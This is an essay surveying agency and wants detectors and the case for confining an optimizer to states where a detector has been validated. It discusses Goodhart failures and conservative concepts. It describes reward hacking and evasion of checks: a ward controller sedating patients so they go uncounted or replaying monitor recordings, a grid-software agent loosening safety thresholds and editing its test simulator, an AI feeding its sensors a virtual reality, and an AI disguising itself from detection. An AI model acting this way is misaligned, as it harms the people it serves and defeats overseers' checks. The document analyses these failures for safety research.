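# Keeping an optimizer within the physical states where an agency or wants detector has been tested

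## What agency and wants detectors are meant to do

A detector of agency or wants is a procedure that takes a description of a physical region and reports which agents or moral patients are in it and what they want. An agent, loosely, is a system that steers outcomes towards a goal. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, even if it can't steer anything. A newborn is a moral patient, and many people would say a fish is too. Interest in such detectors comes mostly from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. To serve the people around it, a system has to identify them. As Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan point out in *Artificial Empathy* (2026), inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring goals from behaviour, skips this step because its usual input is a record of observations and actions that someone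 has already assigned to a particular agent.

### The specification

In its full form, the detector is a physical device that someone points at a chunk of matter, such as a hospital ward with everyone and everything in it, and switches on. It then runs without further intervention, ideally for no more than a few minutes, and doesn't harm anything it scans.

The device starts from a causal graph of the ward, which is a set of variables (a pulse, a drip rate, the position of a blind) with an arrow from one to another wherever changing the first would change the second. The graph covers whatever in the region reacts or stays out of equilibrium, in as much detail as the sensors allow. The device then reports which parts of the graph are moral patients. The designer has to choose and defend a definition of "moral patient", since physics doesn't provide one. The device reports agency separately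 because something can be an agent without being a moral patient, or the reverse. For example, a chess program on a visitor's phone may be an agent but not a moral patient, while a person under deep anaesthesia is a moral patient who isn't steering anything for the moment.

Wants can be local or global. Local wants are what a system would act to bring about if nothing impaired it. For example, the anaesthetised patient would ask for water if awake. This definition has to stay close to the system as it is and avoid an endless regress of reflection. Global wants are what the system would act to bring about if it were fully rational by the standards of its own growth. A smoker on the ward may locally want a cigarette and globally want to quit. Global wants resemble coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had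 thought for longer. In both cases, nobody can carry out the extrapolation exactly, so the device could at best estimate global wants.

The specification also calls for the designer to write the definitions in Lean 4, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check, and to prove that the device correctly represents these properties in whatever it scans. The designer would then test the device in artificial worlds (the Game of Life, in which cells on a board switch on and off by simple rules, and its smoother relatives Lenia and Particle Lenia) before testing it in real life. The proof would show that the device follows its definitions, but not that the definitions capture what people mean by a want, and no set of correct answers exists to check them against. The hope is that people and AI systems could find out what each of them wants, and both get it, even in the presence of an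 AI far stronger than either.

### What counts as an agent

Most of the formal work concerns the agency entry. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that agents act for reasons. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule that leads from what it observes to what it does, if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm would probably change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

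In Kenton and colleagues' worked example, a mouse starts on the middle of three icy squares. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right is changed to 0.1 and the mouse learns of the change, it will switch to going left. To formalize this, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The experimenter intervenes on the mechanisms and observes which other mechanisms respond. If the rule behind the mouse's choice responds to a change in where the cheese lies, the choice is a candidate decision and the cheese a candidate goal. They prove that their algorithms recover the right graph under certain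 assumptions. One is that the experimenter has a well-specified way to measure and set every variable, including the mechanisms, which is a lot to assume on a hospital ward.

The definition has some surprising results. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on doing the same thing if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, for most programs that learn by trial and error, the training process counts as an agent because it adapts, but the finished program does not once it is frozen. The anaesthetised patient doesn't adapt to anything either. The definition of local wants includes a clause about impairment for such cases, which leaves the detector to work out what the unimpaired version of a given body would do.

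Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description maps inputs to outputs directly; an agent description names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it more or less competently. Each kind forms a weighted mixture of many models, and if the two mixtures start out equally credible, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

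where each M is the probability that the mixture assigned to the outputs that the system in fact produced. A falling stone comes out as a device: "it wants to reach the ground" leaves the parabola unexplained, and Newton's laws do not. AlphaGo's policy network (the part of a Go-playing program that proposes moves) comes out as an agent, since "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights. The thermostat sits on the edge. In their gridworld, a small board of squares, the agent models had four possible goals, one for each coloured balloon, and the device models were tables that set a move for each combination of last move and cell ahead.

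The resulting probability is relative to an observer, since it depends on which models go into each mixture and how they are weighted. If device models are penalized for computing time but agent models are not penalized for planning, nearly everything may look like an agent, so Orseau and colleagues propose a compensating penalty on agent models. Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only a system's actual behavior, not what it would have done in other circumstances, so the rock in the pipe could be classified as an agent.

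MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the verdict with a quantity: how well a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, predicts behaviour. Their mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and heads for it 80% of the time. For the utility function "+1 for cheese, −1 for none" they construct model mice of every level of competence, each as random as its level of success permits, and take the one that predicts the real mouse best. Its accuracy, less that of a coin flip, is the score:

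MEG = max over model policies of E[ log P_model(move) − log(1/number of moves) ]

Under maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the best model of a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time also does so 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score. That would be a problem for a detector of wants, but MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version of MEG that fixes it.

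When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where wind blows the agent towards a cliff. When the goal grew from one square to two, the score relative to the true goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4, because doing well had become easier and so was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the unknown goal fell only from 34.3 to 32.1, because the best policy walked to the nearest goal square, and a narrower goal than the real one explained that policy better. A wants detector of this type would have identified that square as what the agent wanted.

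MacDermott and colleagues state two limits of their score. First, it depends on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy is maximally directed towards its own actions, and a goal that nobody thought to measure may go undetected. Second, the score describes behaviour on the distribution where it is measured and need not generalise beyond it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ at the first step and then spend their time in different regions of the board. Checking behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might fix this, but MacDermott and colleagues left that for later work. They also criticise *Discovering Agents* because one can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

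Another approach is to look for influence. In *Detecting agents and subagents*, Armstrong (2015) wanted a way to detect a superintelligent AI at the moment someone switches it on. He takes a slice of space-time around that moment and defines the agent as the part of the slice that it would be most valuable to know about or change. He formalizes this by imagining a resource-gathering program that has access to the whole slice but can pass only a little information to an active copy of itself. Whatever it passes on is the important part. Armstrong concedes that this does not exactly pick out agents, but adds that anything it picks out by mistake must also be very important. The method would still miss any moral patient who has little effect on the future.

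Armstrong turned to importance because agents in general are hard to find. They need not have recognisable sensors, actuators and a written-down goal. He writes that someone could easily hide an agent in the natural movements of the solar system or in internet traffic. It would be hard to detect, and it would be "very hard to define what you would be looking for". If he is right, then for any given detector, some arrangements of ordinary matter contain an agent but are ones the detector can't distinguish from planets or a ward's ventilation system.

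### Whether there is a fact to detect

Each of these definitions requires the person applying it to make choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. To call something an agent, a person must draw a boundary around it, choose the causal variables that decide whether it is the source of its own actions, adopt a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones, and say which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They call these choices a reference frame and hold that its elements are arbitrary. Without a principle to exclude trivial goals, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly pursues the goal "20 degrees", and a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to others.

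Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their case rests on variations of the mouse example. In a grid with no cheese, wandering is as good a strategy as any, so behaviour doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. When there is cheese, it is still unclear whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to hunger, because for each goal one can write down a slightly more specific one that fits the same behaviour. With a second mouse, each animal's best move depends on the other's, so the amount of computation grows very rapidly with the number of possible decisions.

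Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not help, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and because part of a goal may lie in the world outside. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and asked a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. It did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for such a general claim, since raw weights are only one place to look and, as they acknowledge, the kind of classifier may be to blame. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with activations, the internal signals of a running network. They fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with feedback either on every token of the text or on very few, and treated the sparse feedback as a stand-in for goal-directed training. A classifier could tell the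 copies apart on a second dataset. How much this shows about goal-directedness depends mostly on how good the stand-in is, and they admit that ground truth for goal-directedness is hard to establish.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It instead proposes three classes of information processing, with genuine agency possible only in the highest class. The objection accurately describes what Abel and colleagues believe, but it shows that their conclusion is unwelcome rather than false. The proposed hierarchy also provides only a necessary condition, so it can at most rule out agency in a system.

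If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, a detector can be wrong only relative to a model that someone has spelled out. Once someone has fixed the boundary at the patient's skin, listed the variables, and specified a class of utility functions and a distribution of situations, they can measure how well the model predicts what the patient does next. They can also move the water jug and see whether the patient reaches the other way. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms in realistic simulations, and they don't mind others using the existing measures as long as the assumptions are stated and the setting is suitable. But no test could then show whether the patient *really* wants water rather than relief from thirst. This hardly matters for a device that only predicts. It matters a good deal if something is going to act on the answer, because a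 drug that abolishes thirst would satisfy a want for relief but not a want for water.

### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

The recent prototypes are far more modest than the specification. Kuhn and colleagues come nearest to a full detector, since their system has to find the agent as well as infer its policy. It uses a program that has learned one game as its template for an agent. It tries to predict a scene by assuming that something like the template, with adjusted values, is acting there, and it treats whatever it can predict this way as an agent. In the test, the template had learned to collect food on a 15-by-15 board. The agent to be found was heading for the board's lower-left edge, and a decoy wandered at random beside it. After 35 episodes the system imitated the real agent far better than a random walk would and came close to that agent's performance. Kuhn and colleagues claim only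 that the approach is feasible. They used one decoy, a fully visible board, and a hand-picked template that resembled the target, and they did not test the system with several genuine agents.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a known agent, the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They told it to walk to a goal square on boards of 7 to 15 squares a side, compared its moves with the best possible ones, and decoded from its activations a rough map of the board and its planned next steps. The most interesting result for a wants detector is that the model often went after useless keys, so an observer who had not read the instructions could reasonably report that it wanted keys. On boards with a key but no door to unlock, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards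 the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than it did without a key on the board (71.4% against 75.5%).

In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) proposes scoring agency as the distance between a system's implied reward and that of an ideal agent, but reports no experiment. None of this work addresses moral patients, and all the trials took place in software. None of these researchers used a second program to produce situations that their method would get wrong.

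### Search against a detector's score

An optimizer does that second job without being asked. It is a system that searches over actions or states for the one that scores highest, and here the score is computed from the detector's report. In the hospital ward, an optimizer could control the lighting, heating, drug doses, alarms and visiting hours, and it could order equipment and move beds. At every step it would pick the option predicted to give the highest detector reading of how far the occupants have what they want.

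A detector can be reliable on average without being reliable in the worst case. Average-case reliability is a low error rate on states drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as ordinary nights in ordinary wards. Worst-case reliability is a bound on the error that holds for every state in a stated set. Suppose the controller can bring about a million different states of the ward, and the detector misreads ten of them. On a random draw, it errs once in 100,000 times. Suppose also that no correctly read state scores above 0.9, and that one of the misread states has the highest score, 0.95, while the patients are miserable. A controller that picks the highest-scoring state will choose that one every time because of the detector's error, even if it has no intention to deceive anybody.

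The effect also comes in degrees. Write the score of a state as U = V + E, its true value plus the detector's error. If V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected error among states that score u is

E[E | U = u] = u · σ_E² / (σ_V² + σ_E²)

where σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of value and error. With errors a third as large as the differences in value, a tenth of any high score is error on average. The controller gets less than it thinks, but still gets more by searching harder. That comfort depends on the bell curve. If errors are usually tiny and very occasionally enormous, while real differences in value stay moderate, then the very highest scores consist almost entirely of error, and harder search makes the choice worse. This is a form of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities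 tend to break down once a government leans on them for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The definitions of agency suggest which states a ward controller's search might reach. If the detector counts only systems that adapt to changed consequences, heavily sedating a patient removes him and his unmet wants from the count. If it counts whatever an agent model predicts well, the controller can fill the ward with cheap gadgets that steadily pursue and attain some trivial goal. Armstrong foresaw similar attacks on his own definition. An AI could compute a scrambled summary of the positions of all the atoms in the solar system and act on the result, so that every atom became important and the AI no longer stood out. He proposed asking how important the atoms would be if the AI were absent, and he thought the definition was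 more underspecified than easy to hack. But his confidence rested on the enormous impact of what he was trying to detect, and a few sedated patients have no such impact.

A detector's good record on ordinary nights is therefore weak evidence about the nights the controller would choose. The detector seems to need worst-case reliability over every state the controller could reach. If those states include all arrangements of matter in the ward, they include Armstrong's hidden agents too. But a worst-case bound always refers to a stated set, and that set can be smaller if something keeps the controller to states in which people have tested the detector.

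## The argument for restricting the optimizer

The people who run the ward could forbid the controller to bring about any state outside the detector's validated domain, the set of physical states for which there is evidence that the detector is accurate. If a state outside the domain scores higher than everything inside it, the controller has to pass it over. The argument for this restriction has four premises:

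1. The detector is accurate on every state in the domain.
2. A membership test can recognise whether a state belongs to the domain.
3. The controller can keep the world inside the domain.
4. The domain contains states that are good enough to be worth having.

If so, the detector's errors outside the domain no longer matter, because the controller never acts on them. This conclusion doesn't depend on the fourth premise, but without that premise it is of little use, since a controller whose domain contained only last night's ward would do no harm but also nothing useful. The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because an optimizer can exploit loopholes in the boundary as well as in the detector.

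With a validated domain, the designer lists what the optimizer may do and forbids everything else, instead of correcting the detector's errors as they come up. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who notices can rule out both changes, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

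Marklund and colleagues also calculate how much information a safe score requires. They assume that the agent knows its environment and picks the best policy for the score it has, and that the true value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. To reach a safety threshold T, the score must then carry at least

(1/p) · KL(T ‖ v)

bits of information about the true values. Here v is roughly the value that comes from optimizing an arbitrary score, and KL measures how different two coins are that land heads with probabilities T and v. The number p is the probability that a capable agent could produce a given outcome if it tried, for the outcome where this is highest. The bound grows as p shrinks because the designer has to provide fallbacks for outcomes that turn out to be impossible. With T = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it comes to 2.3 million bits, or about 300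 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get to impractical amounts because they think that a single outcome of the grid software, a complete log of its future, might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

The formula suggests why a domain could help. If the designer knows one kind of outcome that is good enough and the controller can always produce it, p is 1 and the bound is small. An ordinary night on the ward may be such a kind. Marklund and colleagues doubt that grouping similar outcomes makes them much easier to attain, but the third premise amounts to claiming that it does for the ward.

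### The bound

Let D be the set of permitted options, U(x) the score of an option and V(x) its true value. Suppose that score and truth differ by at most e on every option in D. Let a be the option in D with the highest score and b the one with the highest true value. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − e ≥ U(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

The first step holds because the error at a is at most e. The second holds because the controller chose a, so a scores at least as high as b. The third holds because the error at b is also at most e. The chosen option is therefore within 2e of the best permitted one.

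The proof makes no assumption about how many options there are or how well the controller searches. A stronger optimizer still loses at most 2e, and one that only finds an option within d of the highest score loses at most 2e + d. The factor of 2 can't be reduced. If the detector scores two states worth 0.85 and 0.81 both at 0.83, the controller may choose the worse one and lose 0.04, twice the detector's error of 0.02.

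Only two errors enter the proof, an overestimate at a and an underestimate at b. Underrating any other state has no effect, but if the detector badly overrates any state in D, that state may become a. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference entry on AI alignment, compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner probably overestimated even if every bidder's estimate is right on average. So the detector can underrate most of the domain, as long as it recognises some of the good states.

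### The ward in numbers

Suppose the controller can reach 1,000,000 states of the ward, and 10,000 of them are in the validated domain, where the detector's error is at most 0.02. Ten states outside the domain score 1.0 but are worth 0, perhaps because the patients are so heavily sedated that the detector doesn't count them. The best validated state is worth 0.85, and the best state overall is worth 0.95.

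An unrestricted controller can pick one of the ten worthless states, which the restriction rules out. The best validated state scores at least 0.83, so the state that the restricted controller picks also scores at least 0.83 and is worth at least 0.81. Compared with the best state of all, the patients lose at most 0.14. The restriction accounts for 0.10 of this loss, because the best state lies outside the domain, and the detector's remaining error accounts for up to 0.04.

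*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names the two kinds of error in this example. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as in the ten sedated wards. In *regressional* Goodhart, selection for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. The restriction deals with the extremal error, but the regressional error remains inside the domain and accounts for the 0.04.

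A bound on the largest error matters much more here than a low average error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether optimization backfires depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, that is, on how common very large gaps are. An error that never exceeds 0.02 rules out such gaps.

If the domain gains one state that scores 1.0 but is worth 0, the mean error might rise only from 0.02 to 0.0201. The controller picks that state, and the patients are as badly off as they would be without any restriction.

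Such a state could easily get in. Nobody will examine 10,000 states of a ward one by one, and a tester who checks 1,000 of them at random will miss a single bad one nine times out of ten. The tester may also make the same mistake as the detector, such as assuming that a patient who can't move or complain is contented.

The restriction has shrunk the set on which the detector needs worst-case accuracy from 1,000,000 states to 10,000. This is a real gain, especially if the 10,000 are ordinary nights that nurses and doctors know how to judge and the rest are not. But it hasn't removed the need for worst-case accuracy, since a single large overestimate inside the domain is enough to ruin the result. (An optimizer that samples at random from the good options could get by with average accuracy, but that is a different proposal.)

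### Accuracy guarantees that are too weak

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) compares a human value function f with an agent's value function g. It assumes that training guarantees some stated resemblance between the two, and studies which guarantees still allow a disastrous optimum. On the ward, f would be the true value of a state and g the score computed from the detector's report.

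Their optimizer starts with a probability distribution that covers all states. As its power k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability is on states where g is close to its maximum. They call g catastrophic if the expected value of f then falls to its minimum for every starting distribution and every optimizer of this type.

The simplest case is a world with N states, values between 0 and 1, and a guarantee that g differs from f, which represents people's values, on at most a fraction β of the states. If f varies between states but is never 1, a catastrophic g exists exactly when β ≥ 1/N. Setting g to 1 at the worst state and equal to f everywhere else produces one, because g is then wrong about only that state but ranks it highest. If β is below 1/N, g must equal f everywhere.

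Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches on a railway, with a train approaching each.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The Boltzmann optimizer multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k·g) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the expected human value is 0.50. It falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and to below 0.01 at k = 50.

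For the ward, the critical error rate is one in a million over all reachable states and one in 10,000 over the validated ones. The restriction therefore raises the critical rate a hundredfold, but the number of misread states has to be zero in both cases.

The threshold is higher if some states are perfect. When m states are worth exactly 1 and f takes at least three different values, a catastrophic g exists exactly when β ≥ (m + 1)/N, because g must be wrong about all the perfect states as well as the worst one. With 100 perfect states, that takes 101 errors. The higher threshold is only partly reassuring, because "catastrophic" means that every optimizer gets the worst result. If g merely rates one terrible state equal to the 100 perfect ones, some optimizers will still choose it.

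Cross and colleagues then allow small errors everywhere. The world is now a box with n dimensions, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a closed room. Both f and g are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. When a state is drawn from some probability density, f and g are guaranteed to differ by more than α with probability less than β. They prove that for every f, and for all α and β between 0 and 1, a catastrophic g exists. To construct it, they flatten f at the top and bottom, by at most α/2, so that nothing reaches 1. Then they add a spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and another that falls to 0 elsewhere so that g still covers the full range. They make the spikes so thin that a random test hits one with probability less than β. A powerful enough optimizer still finds the upward spike, because g reaches 1 nowhere else.

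Restricting the optimizer to a smaller set of states doesn't help if the guarantee there still only limits the error rate, because the same spike in error can fit inside that set. A bound below 1 on the error at every state does help, since the error at the tip of the spike is 1. A limit on how fast the error can change from one state to the next would also rule out very thin spikes. Testing only the worst state anyone can think of achieves little. Cross and colleagues show that even if the sampling distribution puts all its weight on that state, some permitted g still leads arbitrarily close to the minimum.

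In Cross and colleagues' last setting, the agent cares about everything that people care about but may trade it off differently. Human value f and the agent's objective g both increase with every attribute on a list, and the set of feasible combinations of attributes is bounded. A combination is Pareto-optimal if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Cross and colleagues prove that optimizing some such g brings human value down to η or less in the limit if and only if some Pareto-optimal combination is worth η or less to people. Their example is a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but ends up serving as many terrible meals as possible.

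A wants detector could fail like this even if it found every patient and every want. If it overrated entertainment relative to pain relief, the controller might spend the whole budget on televisions. Restricting the optimizer to a domain can help with this kind of error even if the detector lacks worst-case accuracy there, provided that every Pareto-optimal state in the domain is tolerable. Someone has to check this for the domain itself, because excluding the states that are better than a poor state in every respect can make the poor state Pareto-optimal.

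All of these theorems are existence results. Cross and colleagues point out that their spiked function isn't natural, and they don't estimate how likely training is to produce anything like it. A real detector with a low error rate may well have no such spike, but we can't tell that from its error rate.

### Validity domains in engineering

Engineers have used a version of this argument since the 1990s. They fit a model to data from a plant, search for the inputs with the best predicted result, and add a constraint that keeps the search near the data. They call the permitted region a validity domain.

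Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, show what happens when the domain is too wide. They trained a neural network on points that formed a banana shape and searched for its lowest prediction. When the optimizer could search the whole convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points, it chose a point on the hull's edge, outside the banana. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about 3.3. With a boundary that followed the banana, the prediction was −4.3 and the error only 0.11. Of the eight shapes they tried, five had a much larger error with the hull than with the closer boundary, and three had about the same error.

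Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, ran 37,800 experiments on seven mathematical functions with known values. Their baseline was a simple box around the data, and their domain also took the measured outputs into account. When the samples clustered around the true optimum, their domain reduced the median error at the chosen point to between 6% and 68% of the baseline, depending on the function. When the samples were spread evenly, the median error was 9% to 102% of the baseline, so there was no improvement for one function. Enlarging the domain usually increased the error.

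This supports the idea that restricting the search reduces the errors an optimizer encounters, although it doesn't eliminate them. The evidence for wants detectors is indirect. These models had two to ten inputs and the researchers could look up the true answer, neither of which is true on a hospital ward.

### States, actions, plans and search effort

The bound applies to options of any kind, so the designer has to decide what to restrict. Restricting states fits the detector best, because the detector takes states as input. But the controller affects states only through its actions and the ward's response to them, so the designer also has to consider the states the ward passes through on the way and those it drifts into later.

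A restriction on actions is easier to enforce. The designer could allow only normal light levels and prescribed doses, and forbid the controller to order equipment. But a series of ordinary actions can still produce an unusual state, and with 20 permitted actions and ten steps there are about 10 trillion possible sequences. For example, the controller might dim the lights, close the windows, turn up the heating and postpone a round. Each action is ordinary, but the detector may never have been tested on a dark, hot ward that no nurse has visited for hours.

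Marklund and colleagues similarly distinguish *consequentialist* objectives, which evaluate outcomes, from *deontological* ones, which evaluate actions, for example by how well they imitate what people do. They consider consequentialist objectives especially dangerous, but these are also the objectives that let a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer reward an agent for curing it.

The designer could instead approve whole plans, such as a schedule for the night with rules for when a patient wakes up. This takes combinations of actions into account, but a plan can lead to many states. Suppose every permitted plan keeps the ward inside the domain with probability at least 1 − r, all scores and values lie between 0 and 1, and the controller correctly predicts how likely each state is under each plan. Then a plan's expected score differs from its expected value by at most e + r, and the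 chosen plan is within 2(e + r) of the best permitted one. With e = 0.02 and r = 0.01, the maximum loss rises from 0.04 to 0.06.

Limiting search effort makes the controller less likely to find the bad states, but it doesn't exclude any state. If the controller examines 1,000 of the million states at random, it has about a 1% chance of finding one of the ten that score 1.0 and are worth 0. If it examines 100,000, the chance is about 65%. Marklund and colleagues prove that some limit like this can be useful. Suppose the best policies available without any information actually differ in how good they are. Then there is a score with as little information as one likes, and some degree of optimization pressure, that together do better than those policies on average. They call this Goldilocks' law. They write that developers limit optimization in practice by stopping training early or by keeping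 a system close to an earlier version of itself, and that both methods also limit how much value the system can produce.

The theorem doesn't specify how much optimization pressure is right, and the right amount can change even if the rules stay the same. A faster computer or a better search algorithm would find the sedated wards sooner. But a controller that stays inside a domain where the error actually is at most 0.02 could search indefinitely and lose at most 0.04 relative to the best permitted state.

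## Conservative concepts and which errors they avoid

Testers can test the detector on only a limited number of nights, so somebody has to decide which untested nights are similar enough to belong to the validated domain. One proposal is to learn the domain's boundary as a conservative concept, which is simple but includes as few things as possible.

The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with numbers in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. A learner asks about seven numbers and finds out that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of some concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. At least four rules fit these answers:

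| Rule | How many numbers from 1 to 100 it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples apart from being odd. A list of only the examples includes the fewest numbers, but it isn't simple and can never include anything new. A conservative concept is something like the rules between these two.

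The examples fit both rules, which disagree only about 9 and 15, and the learner never queried either number. Which rule is simpler depends on the learner's vocabulary. Someone who already knows what a prime is needs one word for it, while someone who has to define primes from scratch might find it shorter to list the four numbers. The definition has two aims, simplicity and narrowness, and the designer has to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

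A larger penalty for false positives does not make an ordinary classifier conservative if the penalty applies only to the labelled examples. A reader of the Arbital entry suggested penalizing a false positive 100 times as much as a false negative and adding a term that rewards simplicity. Applied only to the labelled examples, that penalty would not rule out "all odd numbers", which makes no mistakes on the seven numbers. The penalty has to depend on how many unlabelled cases the rule admits because, as another commenter explained, the examples may be ambiguous in ways the designer doesn't know about, so the learner has to stay very close to the positive ones.

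### Neither the simplest nor the smallest

Suppose someone asks a powerful AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat, and shows it five good burritos and five other things. None of the ten contains poison. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not mention poison, so a burrito full of botulinum toxin may satisfy it. The designer can add a burrito with botulinum as a negative example, but the learner may still accept one with ricin, and if ricin is added too, one with radioactive iodine. A conservative concept learned from the five good burritos can exclude all three poisons, even if nobody thought of them, because no good burrito contained any. The concept still has to be broad enough to include a sixth burrito whose exact molecules differ from those of the first five.

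Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), use screwdrivers instead. A system gets detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and has to make a screwdriver. If it learns the simplest concept that fits the scans, it may make extremely tiny screwdrivers, because they are cheaper. If it learns the smallest concept, which covers only the 10,000 original screwdrivers, it may report that it can't make any, because it can't copy an original to the precision of the scan. The second failure would come quickly on the ward. No night exactly repeats a tested one, so the controller would already be outside a domain that consisted only of tested states.

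Taylor and colleagues also explain why standard methods don't obviously produce the right concept. If a system searches for the object that its classifier most confidently labels a screwdriver, it finds strange objects that were rare or absent in the training data. Adding these as labelled examples helps only partly, because people may find them hard to judge and the search will find new ones after retraining. Another method uses one program to make objects and a second to distinguish them from the originals. Distinguishing objects can be far easier than making them, so a system that doesn't have the exact shade of paint on the original handles might never produce an acceptable screwdriver. Comparing objects only on a few important features could avoid this, but the program that extracts the features may itself fail on strange inputs.

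They leave open whether conservative concepts are a "natural kind", meaning one thing to discover, or only a collection of intuitions about examples. The question matters less for the validated domain, because the designer needs only a boundary that admits enough good nights and no nights that the detector badly overrates, not the one correct notion of an ordinary night. But nobody has shown that simplicity and narrowness together produce such a boundary.

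### Readings and what causes them

A poisonous burrito and a safe one can look identical in a photograph. Arbital therefore draws the boundary around the causes of sensor readings, as the AI models them, rather than around the readings themselves. The same applies to the detector, which gets its description of the ward from instruments. If the controller replays recordings from an ordinary day through the ward's monitors, a membership test based only on the readings will classify the ward's state as ordinary, whatever is happening there.

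Taylor and colleagues work through how a system might learn a goal about the world instead of its sensors. People put a sandwich in a room, and the system stores the state G that it believes the world is in. It then scores any other state S by

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

where φ reduces a full description of the world to a short list of numbers. Everything depends on φ. A real sandwich must come out close to G, while a printed picture in front of the camera, with a rock of the right weight on the scale and a person tricked into pressing the "food" button, must come out far away.

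The picture and the sandwich produce the same readings now but not later, since moving the camera would reveal the paper. So the system could choose a φ that helps predict future readings. This fails if the system unplugs its sensors and connects them to a virtual reality it has programmed, because the future readings can then match those from a real sandwich indefinitely. Taylor and colleagues also suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the system plugs itself in, it could still turn back and see an empty table, so φ is far from its value for a real sandwich. If φ can't jump, it must still be far from that value a moment later. They present this as an idea worth exploring that nobody has yet formalized.

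On the ward, this would mean judging a quiet night partly by how it came about. Replayed recordings would be outside the domain because someone or something had connected a recorder. This works only if the system detected the connection and its model of the ward includes recorders.

### Conservative plans and flagged steps

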